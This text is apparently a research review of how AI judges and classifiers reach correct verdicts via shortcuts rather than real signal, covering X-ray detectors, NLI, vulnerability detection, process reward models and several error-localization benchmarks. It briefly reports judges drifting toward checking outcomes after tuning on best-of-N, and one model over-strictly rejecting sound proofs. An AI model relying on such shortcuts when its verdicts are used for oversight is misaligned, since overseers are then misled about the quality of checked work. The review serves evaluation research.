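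DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied a more extreme case. Developers of early COVID-19 detectors often took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this design, taking positives from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites, and negatives from the NIH. Their networks did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did much worse on the first dataset, although the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

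A classifier's performance can drop at a new hospital even if it looks in the right place. The Spanish data counted patients as positive if they had a positive laboratory test, and some of them may have had nothing visible on their X-rays. But the drop persisted when DeGrave and colleagues counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Simpler models also showed the drop, so the size of the network wasn't the cause either.

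Heat maps highlighted the left and right markers, which differed in style between the sources, so the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray by about a million and divided the odds for the positive one by about 280. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive X-ray's score more than the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative X-ray's score more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they usually appeared in the positive X-rays, also raised the score.

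The networks may also have learned something about the disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained a separate system to redraw negative X-rays to look positive, and positive ones to look negative. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also the markers and the edges of the image. A classifier could therefore combine signs of disease with these unrelated cues.

A test at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex about as well at new hospitals as at familiar ones. If more men than women have the disease in both places, responding to sex will improve a classifier's performance in both. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They measured a loss of half the performance at new hospitals, but not how much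 of the remainder came from shortcuts that also work there.

Heat maps show where in an image a classifier responds but not what it responds to, so they don't solve this problem. Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 squares and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify an X-ray's source with at least 95% certainty. The squares over the lungs contain traces of the scanner and the image processing as well as signs of any disease. A classifier that detects pneumonia and one that recognizes the hospital could therefore both produce a heat map centered on the lungs.

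### Scoring detection and location together

Radiologists faced a similar problem with human readers long before they used neural networks. A reader can correctly call a patient back for more tests while pointing at the wrong spot. The usual measure, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, treats this as fully correct.

To draw an ROC curve, an evaluator asks the reader to rate how suspicious each image looks, then tries every cutoff for calling a patient back. At each cutoff, the vertical axis shows the share of diseased patients called back, and the horizontal axis shows the share of healthy ones. The area under the curve is the AUC. In the *localization ROC curve*, which Starr and colleagues introduced in 1975, the reader also marks the most suspicious spot. The horizontal axis stays the same, but a diseased patient who is called back counts on the vertical axis only if the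 mark is on the disease or within an agreed distance of it.

Suppose a radiologist reads eight X-rays, four of which show a tumor:

| Patient | Tumor | Suspicion (0–100) | Marked spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 90 | on the tumor |
| B | yes | 80 | elsewhere |
| C | yes | 70 | on the tumor |
| D | yes | 40 | elsewhere |
| E | no | 60 | no tumor to find |
| F | no | 30 | no tumor to find |
| G | no | 20 | no tumor to find |
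| H | no | 10 | no tumor to find |

With a cutoff of 50, the radiologist calls back A, B, C and E. On the ordinary curve, that is three of the four diseased patients and one of the four healthy ones. On the localization curve, patient B no longer counts, so the score is two of four, with the same false alarm.

The areas differ even more. The diseased patient has the higher suspicion score in 15 of the 16 possible pairings of a diseased patient with a healthy one, so the area under the ordinary curve is 0.94. The mark is also correct in only eight of those 15 pairs, so the area under the localization curve is 8/16, or 0.50. The ordinary curve always reaches 1 once the cutoff is low enough to call everyone back, while the localization curve rises only to the reader's localization accuracy, which here is also 0.50.

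Some difference between the two areas is normal even for a reader who uses no shortcut, and Swensson's 1996 model of the task can be used to calculate how much. The model assumes that a reader finds an image as suspicious as its most suspicious spot. For a pair of images, one diseased and one healthy, three spots matter: the tumor, the most suspicious healthy spot in the diseased image, and the most suspicious spot in the healthy image. The area under the localization curve is the probability, p, that the tumor looks the most suspicious of the three, because the reader then both marks the tumor and ranks the diseased image higher.

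If healthy tissue looks the same in both images, and its appearance has nothing to do with how obvious the tumor is, the other two spots are equally likely to come out on top the rest of the time. The reader ranks the diseased image higher whenever either of its two spots is the most suspicious. The ordinary area is therefore

p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2.

For the radiologist above, an ordinary area of 0.94 implies a localization area of about 0.88, well above the actual 0.50. Eight patients are too few to conclude anything, but the same discrepancy in a large sample would mean that the suspicion scores contained information that didn't come from the marked spots. That information could come from a hospital's marker or from a legitimate sign of illness elsewhere in the image, so the discrepancy is a reason to look for a spurious cue but doesn't prove that there is one.

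To draw the curve for a process reward model, one can use its lowest step score as the suspicion score for the whole solution and the step with that score as the marked spot. Neither of the X-ray studies drew such a curve, and most of their labels give a disease but not its location. Zhang and Beheshti's 2026 test on paired clinical notes recorded both a verdict and a location, but the verdicts were yes or no instead of suspicion scores, which yields one point instead of a curve.

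### Sentences that share the same words

In some tasks, no single part of the input can be marked as the right place to look. In natural language inference, for example, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A classifier could get this right by understanding the sentences, or by noticing that every important word of the second sentence appears in the first. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) distinguished between these explanations using pairs such as "The actor was paid by the judge" and "The actor paid the judge", where the words still overlap but the first sentence doesn't imply the second.

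There was good reason to suspect that classifiers relied on word overlap. In MNLI, the standard training set for the task, a rule based on overlap gives the right answer for 2,158 pairs and the wrong one for only 261. About half of the 261 have "not" or a similar word in the first sentence but not the second, so a classifier could label them correctly with a second shortcut based on negation.

McCoy and colleagues trained four classifiers on MNLI and tested them on 30,000 new sentence pairs built from templates. The strongest, BERT, scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. On the new word-overlap pairs, it was right 95% of the time when the first sentence implied the second, and 16% of the time when it didn't. The other three scored between 67% and 77% on the ordinary test, but only 1% or 2% on word-overlap pairs where the first sentence didn't imply the second.

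Scores this far below the 50% expected from guessing suggest more than difficulty with the new sentences, which would have led to mistakes in both directions, as it did for people. Online workers who judged a sample of the pairs were right 75% of the time when the implication held and 77% when it didn't, whereas the classifiers nearly always answered that it held. Because the words overlap in all the new pairs, the test can't rule out that the classifiers answer "yes" to any short, simple sentences of this kind. McCoy and colleagues say only that the behavior is consistent with the shortcut.

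BERT could probably tell subjects from objects, since other research had found that it could match verbs with their subjects, which requires that distinction. Yet it misclassified every pair in which the subject and object were swapped. When the researchers added 30,000 examples like the misleading ones to the training data, an increase of about 8%, BERT's accuracy on the misleading pairs rose to nearly 100%. Its score on the ordinary test rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so that score did not show whether a classifier could handle misleading pairs.

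The extra training didn't always replace the shortcut with understanding, and in one variation BERT apparently learned a different shortcut instead. McCoy and colleagues had left out some types of sentence to see whether BERT would apply what it had learned to them. BERT then failed on every passive sentence that did imply its partner, perhaps because most of the passives in its training data had been examples where the implication failed.

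### Vulnerable code

In software security, a classifier may not be given the information it needs to reach the correct label for the right reason. In most research on detecting vulnerabilities with machine learning, the classifier gets one function, a self-contained piece of a program, and predicts whether it has a security flaw. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, found this setup in 88% of 81 papers from leading conferences and journals.

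One example is a function that divides by a number called num_splits. The program crashes if a caller passes in zero, but if every caller checks for zero first, there is nothing to exploit. A classifier that points to the line with the division has found the right place, but it can't determine from the function alone whether the function is vulnerable.

Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 300 functions labeled vulnerable, 100 from each of three widely used datasets. Only 151 were actually vulnerable, and each of those vulnerabilities depended on something outside the function. Many of the other functions had merely changed in the same update that fixed a flaw somewhere else. For 82 of 90 functions labeled secure, the researchers could also describe a context that would make the function vulnerable.

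Classifiers nevertheless score well on these datasets. On one of them, BigVul, the best published F1 score was 0.96. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged functions that are labeled vulnerable) and recall (the share of functions labeled vulnerable that the classifier flags). A simple model given only each function's word counts reached 0.86, so a classifier can achieve most of that score without analyzing what the code does.

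The results on the other two datasets are weaker evidence. On Devign, the word-count classifier scored 0.62 against a best published score of 0.68, but flagging every function as vulnerable would score about 0.65, because nearly half are labeled that way. Accuracy is a more useful measure on Devign, and the word-count classifier still came close, with 63% against 68%. On DiverseVul, it scored only 0.11 against 0.48. Risse and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved that the leading classifiers use such cues, although they later call spurious correlations the only plausible explanation.

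Language models can at least be asked for their reasons. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) tested eight of them on 228 pieces of code and assessed their reasoning as well as their answers. The answers changed between runs, and the reasoning was often wrong or didn't match the answer. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so these results are weak evidence of what current ones can do, but current models can be checked the same way.

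Location is harder to score for a flaw in code than for a tumor. Of the 81 papers in Risse and colleagues' survey, 15 asked for the faulty line or statement, but the line alone often doesn't show whether the code is vulnerable, as with the division by num_splits. It may also be unclear which line to count as correct. Earlier research cited in the survey found that programmers fixed about a quarter of vulnerabilities by changing code in a different function from the one where the failure occurred.

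Risse and colleagues suggest asking for the conditions under which a function becomes vulnerable, or for a test case that exploits the flaw. A working exploit confirms that the flaw is real and shows how it arises, so no one has to agree on a line number. Failing to produce one is much weaker evidence that the function is safe, since a flaw may exist but be hard to exploit.

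## Benchmarks that score both the verdict and the location of the error

Errors are easier to locate in written mathematics than in program code. A solution comes in steps, each step should follow from the ones before it, and trained readers can often agree on the first one that fails. Reaching agreement still takes a lot of expert time, and there are few benchmarks of this kind.

### How ProcessBench labels and scores errors

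Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench from four collections of math problems: GSM8K (grade school), MATH (competition), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both up to olympiad level). Twelve open models wrote the solutions. Some models put a line break after every equation and others wrote a whole argument as one paragraph, so the researchers had a model divide every solution again into steps of comparable size.

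Three annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics then marked the first wrong step of each solution, or marked that there was none. If they disagreed, up to two more annotators joined until three gave the same answer. The researchers dropped any solution on which no three agreed, and they lost about 30% of their material during annotation. Among the 3,400 solutions that remained, the first three annotators had all agreed on 80.1% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but only 47.8% of the flawed ones. The annotators also had a reference solution, which the judges under test do not get. Since the lost solutions probably included many of the hardest to label, scores on the rest may somewhat overstate how well the judges perform.

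The benchmark's main score, F1, combines two accuracies. On Omni-MATH, for example, one process reward model named the right step in 29.8% of the flawed solutions and passed 86.1% of the sound ones. The harmonic mean is

F1 = 2 × 29.8 × 86.1 / (29.8 + 86.1) = 44.3.

An ordinary average would give 58.0.

F1 combines how well the judge recognizes sound solutions with how well it locates errors in flawed ones. It leaves out how often the judge flags a flawed solution at any step, whether or not the step is the right one. Researchers therefore can't calculate a localization gap from F1 alone, and have to run a second test to compare localization with selection.

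### The same judges on two tests

Zhang and colleagues, from the Alibaba team that made ProcessBench, did this in 2025. They trained several process reward models from one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, using different sources of step labels. Some labels came from Monte Carlo estimation, some from a larger language model that checked each step, and some from annotators paid by Lightman and colleagues. The selection test was best-of-8, averaged over seven sets of problems.

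| Source of the step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, the team's own data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model, same solutions | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Monte Carlo, the public Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |

The judges in the first three rows rank in opposite order on the two tests, but the results are too weak to show that whatever makes a judge good at selection makes it bad at finding errors. The fourth judge comes last on both tests. The best-of-8 scores of the first three lie within one point, and about two thirds of that point comes from one of the seven sets, Minerva Math, where the Monte Carlo judge leads the human-labeled one by 4.8 points. Its average lead on the other six sets is about 0.4 points, and the human-labeled judge is slightly ahead on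 OlympiadBench. All four judges score below the 66.2 that comes from choosing the most frequent answer without a judge.

A more cautious reading is that a 16-point difference on the other test hardly shows up in best-of-8 results. A developer who looked only at best-of-8 results would have had no reason to pay for human labels, and might have concluded that the labels did slight harm.

The F1 scores also need to be split into results on flawed and sound solutions. Averaged over the four problem sets, the team's Monte Carlo judge named the right step in 30.6% of flawed solutions, the judge with labels from a language model in 31.1%, and the human-labeled judge in 41.7%. The first two are about equally good at finding errors, but the Monte Carlo judge passed only 64.7% of sound solutions, while the judge with language-model labels passed 96.6%. Much of the Monte Carlo judge's low F1 score comes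 from objecting to correct work.

The same paper shows a starker contrast between two larger judges, both with 72 billion parameters. A scalar reward model scores 68.9 on best-of-8 and 38.9 on ProcessBench, while the process reward model that the team released scores 69.3 and 78.3. Both best-of-8 scores are well above the score from choosing the most frequent answer. To locate errors with the scalar model, Zhang and colleagues split each solution into separate inputs, one per step, and scored each input. The model had not learned to score such inputs, and it passed only about half of the sound solutions, so its 38.9 may be weak evidence of why it prefers one complete answer to another. Still, the results show that two judges can select answers about equally well when only one is useful for finding errors.

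The two abilities do not have to trade off. The team's smaller released model, with 7 billion parameters, scores 67.6 on best-of-8 and 73.5 on ProcessBench, higher than all four judges in the table on both. The team trained it only on solutions for which the Monte Carlo labels and the language model's labels agreed on the location of the error. In a trial on the 860,000 samples, this filter removed about 60% of the data, and the judge trained on the rest found errors about as well as one trained on all the language model's labels.

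### What Monte Carlo labels teach

Monte Carlo labels have a particular bias, which a little arithmetic makes plain. In the version that worked best for Zhang and colleagues, a step counts as wrong only if all eight attempts to finish the solution from there miss the right answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, then

P(step labeled wrong) = (1 − q)^8.

The step's own correctness matters only through its effect on q.

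On grade-school problems this does little harm. After a sound step, the model might reach the answer nine times out of ten, so the chance that all eight attempts fail and the step is labeled wrong is one in a hundred million. After a false step, the model usually fails every time. On an olympiad problem, the model might reach the answer only one time in ten after a sound step, which gives that step a 43% chance of being labeled wrong. A false step that the model sometimes notices and repairs could have the same one-in-ten success rate and would get the same mixture of labels, so a judge trained on these labels couldn't learn to tell the two steps apart.

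On GSM8K, the team's Monte Carlo judge has an F1 of 74.0, compared with 68.2 for the judge trained on human labels and 60.9 for the one trained on the language model's labels. On OlympiadBench, the Monte Carlo judge rejects 59% of the sound solutions and its F1 drops to 19.4, compared with 50.7 and 39.4 for the other two. The judge trained on human labels did much better on these harder problems, even though the annotators had labeled only MATH problems.

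A judge trained this way learns to estimate q, the probability that the solution will reach the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that this makes it a *value model*, which predicts the outcome rather than judging the current step. These predictions are useful for choosing among solutions. By the last step, the solution has given its answer, so q should be close to 0 or 1.

Their experiments with different ways of combining step scores support this account. Judges trained on Monte Carlo labels selected better answers using only the last step's score than using the product of all the scores or the lowest one. For judges trained on human labels or a language model's labels, the last score did worse. The 65.9 in the table came from multiplying the scores, so it may understate how well the Monte Carlo judge can select answers.

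Changing the threshold doesn't fix the labels. The more of the eight attempts Zhang and colleagues required to succeed before counting a step as correct, the worse both selection and localization got. A stricter rule rejects more of the false steps that the model can repair, but it also rejects more sound steps in hard problems. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, from September 2026, still reports a very low F1 for a process reward model trained on automatically generated labels, and finds that annotated steps remain particularly important for this test.

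The position of the lowest step score also suggests that some judges are predicting the outcome. When a judge multiplies its step scores, the lowest one reduces the solution's total score the most. In four public process reward models, including one trained on the Math-Shepherd data, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. In a seven-step solution, chance would put it there about 14% of the time, and most of the errors that annotators found in ProcessBench come early. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such judges have shifted from checking the process to checking the outcome, and they blame developers' habit of tuning judges on best-of-N. Their own released models put the lowest score on the final step much less often.

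### Flawed steps that lead to the right answer

Solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning should reveal whether a judge relies on the final answer. ProcessBench contains 521 of them, about half from Omni-MATH. Zhang and colleagues found that every public process reward model they tried, apart from their own two, located the error in fewer than half of these solutions. They argue that tolerating such errors inflates best-of-N scores, which depend only on the final answer.

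The comparison with wrong-answer solutions complicates the argument. The published figures for Omni-MATH give accuracy on all 759 flawed solutions and on the 259 with right answers, so accuracy on the 500 with wrong answers can be calculated from them.

| Process reward model | Right step named, wrong answer | Right step named, right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Math-Shepherd labels | 5% | 1% |
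| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 14% | 13% |
| Trained on human labels | 31% | 28% |
| Released by the team, 7 billion parameters | 55% | 56% |
| Released by the team, 72 billion parameters | 65% | 64% |

Most of these judges detect errors almost equally well whether or not the solution ends in the right answer. The weak ones miss errors in right-answer solutions because they miss errors in general. Even Skywork, one of the models with more than 40% of their lowest scores on the final step, shows no real drop when the final answer is right.

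A judge's verdicts could still depend heavily on the final answer even if it locates errors equally poorly in solutions with right and wrong answers. A judge that notices only a wrong result will object to the last step, and ProcessBench gives it no credit for that because the real error came earlier. Comparing the share of each group that the judge flags at *any* step would help reveal this dependence. The evidence against such dependence is stronger for the two released models. They name the right step in more than half of the solutions whether or not the final answer is right, which they couldn't do just by comparing answers.

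### Naming the error in medicine, science and code

Mathematics is unusually clear-cut, so a judge that can find an error in algebra may not be able to find one in a medical diagnosis. Recchia and colleagues assembled FindTheFlaws to test a wider range of subjects. Its five datasets cover medicine, graduate-level science, university mathematics, programming, and a mixed set of arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language with a strict grammar.

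They complained that researchers had neglected judges' reasons, partly because those reasons can help diagnose why a judge fails. In *debate*, one proposal for supervising advanced AI, two systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. If the judge becomes less accurate as the questions get harder, the questions may simply be harder to judge, or the debaters may have discovered that bad arguments win. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need a record of the actual flaws as well as of which verdicts were right.

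For the medical set, Recchia and colleagues chose exam questions that an earlier GPT-4 model mostly got wrong. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each, writing down what was wrong with the model's answer. For the science set, experts reworked a model's flawed solutions until they might fool someone outside the field. The judge under test labels each solution as flawed or not and describes any error, and a Claude model checks whether the description matches the expert's. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that this grader may score some styles of explanation higher than others.

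These are results from early 2025 for two OpenAI models, o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, and GPT-4o, which doesn't.

| Judge and dataset | Flawed solutions flagged | Correct solutions flagged | Expert's error named |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, medicine | 78% | 0% | 66% |
| o3-mini, mathematics | 99% | 23% | 75% |
| o3-mini, science | 96% | 45% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 48% | 2% | 30% |
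| GPT-4o, mathematics | 82% | 29% | 52% |
| GPT-4o, science | 75% | 34% | 41% |

After correction for false alarms, o3-mini's gap is about 12 points in medicine, 24 in mathematics and 31 in science. GPT-4o's gaps are 17, 23 and 21 points. o3-mini's gap is wider in science because it detects many more flaws than GPT-4o but doesn't describe all the extra ones in the expert's terms. Ranking judges by gap size would therefore put GPT-4o ahead in science, although it is worse at both tasks.

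Recchia and colleagues also note that, in the science set, the two models have nearly the same F1 for their verdicts, 0.69 and 0.70, but o3-mini's rate of naming the error is 21 points higher. They infer that recognizing that a solution is flawed and saying what is wrong with it are distinct abilities. They may be, but this F1 treats correct solutions as the positive class, and it doesn't show that GPT-4o flagged far fewer of the flawed ones. Among the flawed solutions each model flagged, GPT-4o named the error in roughly 55% and o3-mini in 65%. More than half of the 21-point gap comes from flawed solutions that GPT-4o did not flag.

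Recchia and colleagues repeated the tests with o3 and Claude Opus 4, both released in spring 2025, and the best scores for naming the error rose on every set below.

| Dataset | Best model, early 2025 | Best model, later in 2025 | Comparison score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
| Mathematics | 75% | 87% | 91% (o3 with both solutions, labeled) |
| Science | 65% | 69% | 79% (o3 with both solutions, labeled) |
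| Arguments about programs | 61% | 77% | 60% (one programmer) |
| Arguments about programs with the right verdict | 24% | 40% | 26% (one programmer) |

The last row is the hardest test in the collection. Each item pairs a correct verdict on whether a program works with a bad argument for it, and the judge has to find the flaw in the argument. The best model managed this 40% of the time and the programmer 26%. Recchia and colleagues examined the failures and found that both models and people often missed subtle errors when the conclusion was correct. The low human score suggests that some of these items have no single agreed flaw, so 40% may be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks.

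### Agents that search, book and delete

A language model that acts as an agent can search the web, run commands or change a customer's booking, and its mistakes may be impossible to undo. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 runs by such agents, and two people labeled each of the 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or harmful. The neutral label covers reasonable exploration that leads nowhere, such as opening a dead link. A step that builds on an earlier mistake counts as harmful until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated part of the task.

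Judges get two scores. Step accuracy is the share of all steps they label as the annotators did. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which they pick the same first harmful step as the annotators, or agree with them that there isn't one. The best of 20 models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash in its reasoning mode, scored 81.6% on step accuracy and 65.8% on first-error accuracy.

Step accuracy scores a judge's labels for individual steps, not its verdict on the run, so the 16-point difference between step accuracy and first-error accuracy isn't a localization gap. Step accuracy also has a high baseline. Based on the label proportions in the four task sets, a judge that called every step helpful would score roughly 63%. On a scale where that judge scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1, 81.6% becomes about 0.5. First-error accuracy would need its own correction for the runs that contain no harmful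 step.

The labeling rule also penalizes a judge only lightly for noticing an error late. Suppose an agent misreads a search result in the second of ten steps and never recovers, so steps 2 to 10 are all harmful. A judge that first notices a problem at step 4 labels eight of the ten steps correctly but still misses the first error. Fan and colleagues suspect that this happens often, since one early mistake can spoil every later step and the later damage is easier to see than its cause.

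Their results by task set support this. The sets differ in average run length, as calculated from the published step counts.

| Task set | Average steps per run | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions answered from Wikipedia) | 4 | 75.8% | 70.4% |
| GAIA (open web research) | 7 | 79.7% | 65.2% |
| BFCL (multi-turn tool use) | 10 | 81.8% | 64.0% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 14 | 83.4% | 63.6% |

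As the runs get longer, the best judge gets better at labeling steps but worse at finding the first error. This is consistent with long records being harder to search, but the four sets also differ in many other ways, and the longer ones contain a larger share of helpful steps.

Fan and colleagues also asked the models for a verdict on whether each run had succeeded. Across the 20 models, accuracy on that question had a correlation of 0.81 with step accuracy. But some Llama and Qwen models were right about the outcome equally often, around 57% of the time, and differed markedly in step accuracy, so they would have scored the same on a test of outcomes alone.

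Step labels also had some practical use. In a best-of-8 test on GAIA, DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode chose a successful run for 56.6% of tasks when it used only its verdict on the outcome, and for 64.2% when it also used its step labels to choose among the runs it had approved. All the reported percentages fit a test of 53 tasks, so the improvement amounts to four tasks for DeepSeek-V3.2 and one for Gemini 3 Flash.

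### Written proofs

A proof has no final answer, so a judge can't reach the right verdict just by checking one. The first error is also a poor target for the judge to locate, because long proofs often contain a harmless slip before the mistake that invalidates them. A judge that reports only the slip hasn't identified why the proof fails.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on 888 proofs written by language models, at the level of undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying exams. Experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from those that a small correction would repair. A judge has to accept or reject each proof and explain why. Another model then compares the explanation with the experts' analysis, and its gradings agreed with human ones 96.7% of the time. In the stricter score, rejecting a flawed proof counts only if the judge's reasons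 match the experts' analysis.

The table gives both scores for five of the models, all available by mid-2026. The fourth column corrects the rejection rate for false alarms.

| Judge | Sound proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected, corrected | Rejected for matching reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 21.1% | 73.3% | 66% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 70.6% | 62% | 55.8% |
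| GLM-5.2 | 17.5% | 66.9% | 60% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 49.0% | 46% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 37.9% | 36% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 rejects 73.3% of the flawed proofs but gives matching reasons for only 55.1%, a gap of 18 points. Kong and colleagues found an average gap of 12.3 points across all 11 models, and warn that scoring only the verdict substantially overestimates how well models can check proofs. The correction reduces the gap from 18 points to about 11 for GPT-5.5 and from 15 to about 7 for DeepSeek.

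There is direct evidence that false alarms contribute to this problem. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 sound proofs in the set that Kong and colleagues analyzed. In 94 of those cases it was too strict, treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real mistake. If it rejects a flawed proof on the same grounds, it reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason, because its standard of rigor differs from the experts'.

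Claude Opus 4.8 has almost no gap, but it accepts 62% of the flawed proofs. It rarely objects, and when it does, it is nearly always right about the reason, so its individual rejections are easier to trust. GPT-5.5 is the better choice for keeping out bad proofs, despite its wider gap.

All these scores would probably be higher on ordinary proofs, because the researchers kept proofs on which a smaller model's verdicts varied between attempts and discarded those that were easy for it to judge.

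Much of what remains may again be a matter of searching. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, tested a way to make the search shorter. Computers can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, partly because it consists of self-contained units, but translating research mathematics into Lean can take months. Their method keeps the units and drops the formal language:

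1. A language model rewrites the proof as a set of modules in ordinary language, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument that connects them.
2. The same model checks each module separately, taking for granted the conclusions of any other modules it uses.
3. A final pass decides which of the reported problems are serious and, where needed, traces them back to steps of the original.
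4. The whole procedure runs several times, and an objection in any run counts.

In one example, from a solution to a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem, a lemma establishes that a set can't contain both a number d and its negative. A later lemma uses this as if it established that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. That doesn't follow, because the set could contain 2 and −3. Someone reading straight through might miss the change, but it is hard to overlook when the two statements are side by side.

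On Hard2Verify, a set of 200 AI-written competition proofs with a label for every step, this modular method and a plain prompt both found about 90% of the wrong steps with GPT-5.4 mini, but the modular method raised fewer false objections. The 90% figure isn't comparable with the single-attempt scores above, because eight runs give a judge eight chances to find each error, and more chances to object to sound steps. The difference was larger on 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their authors had later corrected, where the modular method found significantly more of the errors than the plain prompt did. Both methods used the same model, so it must have been able to recognize errors that it missed when it had to search a whole paper.

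### Whether the gap has narrowed

Models have become much better at locating errors since the first of these benchmarks. On ProcessBench in 2024, Zheng and colleagues measured an F1 of 61.9 for GPT-4o and 87.9 for o1-mini, an early reasoning model. Even on Omni-MATH, o1-mini identified the right step in 74.8% of flawed solutions and accepted 91.7% of sound ones. The process reward models then in public use had average F1 scores between 27 and 42. Reasoning before answering seems to have helped more than any specialized training available at the time.

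In FindTheFlaws, the gap between flagging a flawed solution and naming its error clearly narrowed in mathematics. In early 2025, o3-mini flagged 99% of the flawed mathematics solutions and named the error in 75%, a raw gap of 24 points. In the later round, the best model named the error in 87%, so its raw gap was at most 13 points even if it flagged every flawed solution. The science results don't show whether the gap narrowed, because the share of errors named rose by only four points.

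The proof results come from newer models on much harder material, and the five judges in the table still show corrected gaps of up to 11 points. These 2026 results show that the gap had not disappeared by the middle of that year, at least for proofs near the limit of what models can check. They can't be combined with the earlier figures to show a trend, because the proofs, the definition of a match and the selection of items are all different. Stronger models have also come out since.

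### The same scores from different cues

None of these benchmarks can identify the cue behind an unexplained correct verdict, because their solutions are not edited to vary one feature at a time. In the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, flawed solutions average 8.6 steps and sound ones 7.4, so a judge that tended to reject long solutions would do better than chance at telling them apart. A judge might also beat chance by detecting phrases that a model uses when it is stuck, or by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. All three judges could then get some credit for localization by guessing an early step, where most errors are, and could end up with the same verdict and location scores.

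## Experiments that give or withhold the reference answer

Experimenters can test indirectly whether a judge checks a solution's steps or only compares its final answer by varying what the judge is told about the right answer. If the verdict changes when only that information changes, the judge isn't relying on the steps alone. Yeadon and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on physics questions.

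### The solutions and their labels

The questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 questions chosen to be hard for the best models. Yeadon and colleagues kept text-only physics questions that have one exact answer and need several steps of reasoning, then removed ill-posed ones, which left 79. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a numbered solution to every question, for a total of 237 solutions. The researchers inserted no errors, so those in the solutions are the models' own.

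Each solution needed two labels, one for whether its final answer was right and one for its first error step, if any. Physicists labeled 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models separately labeled all of them through a debate. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a label, GPT-5.5 argued against it, and Claude replied, then gave a final label after receiving one that GPT-5.5 had produced independently. The lead author settled disagreements without knowing which side had proposed which label. This produced 130 sound solutions with right answers, 83 flawed ones with wrong answers, and 24 flawed ones with right answers.

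Eight other models acted as judges, ranging from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Fable 5. Each judge reported whether a solution contained an error, which step came first if so, and how confident it was. The main conditions differed in what the judge knew:

1. The judge saw the problem and the solution, with no reference answer.
2. It also saw the reference answer, described as unverified and possibly wrong.
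3. It saw the same answer described as known to be correct, with a warning that a right answer can follow from faulty reasoning.
4. It gave a verdict without the answer, then saw the certified answer and could revise.

### Better verdicts, but not much better locations

The table gives averages across the eight judges. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of flawed solutions a judge flags and the share of sound ones it passes, so guessing scores 0.5.

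| What the judge knew | Balanced accuracy | Localization accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 0.637 | 0.261 |
| Unverified answer | 0.712 | 0.291 |
| Certified answer | 0.796 | 0.379 |
| Certified answer, after a first verdict without it | 0.783 | 0.418 |

With the certified answer, judges flagged 83.6% of the flawed solutions, up from 61.9%, and passed 75.7% of the sound ones, up from 65.5%. Nearly half of the improvement in verdicts came from an answer that the prompt told the judges not to trust.

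In these averages, detection corrected for false alarms was about 0.42 without the answer and 0.78 with it. Localization, corrected for random guessing, rose only from 0.20 to 0.31. The localization gap therefore grew from about 0.22 to 0.48, although the judges and solutions were the same. Studies could report very different gaps for the same judge depending on whether they supply the answer.

Yeadon and colleagues compare the judges with a rule that ignores the reasoning. It flags a solution if the final answer differs from the certified one and passes it otherwise. The rule catches all 83 flawed solutions with wrong answers but none of the 24 with right answers, so it catches 77.6% of the flawed solutions overall. It also passes all 130 sound solutions. The rule can't locate errors, but its balanced accuracy is 0.888, well above the judges' average.

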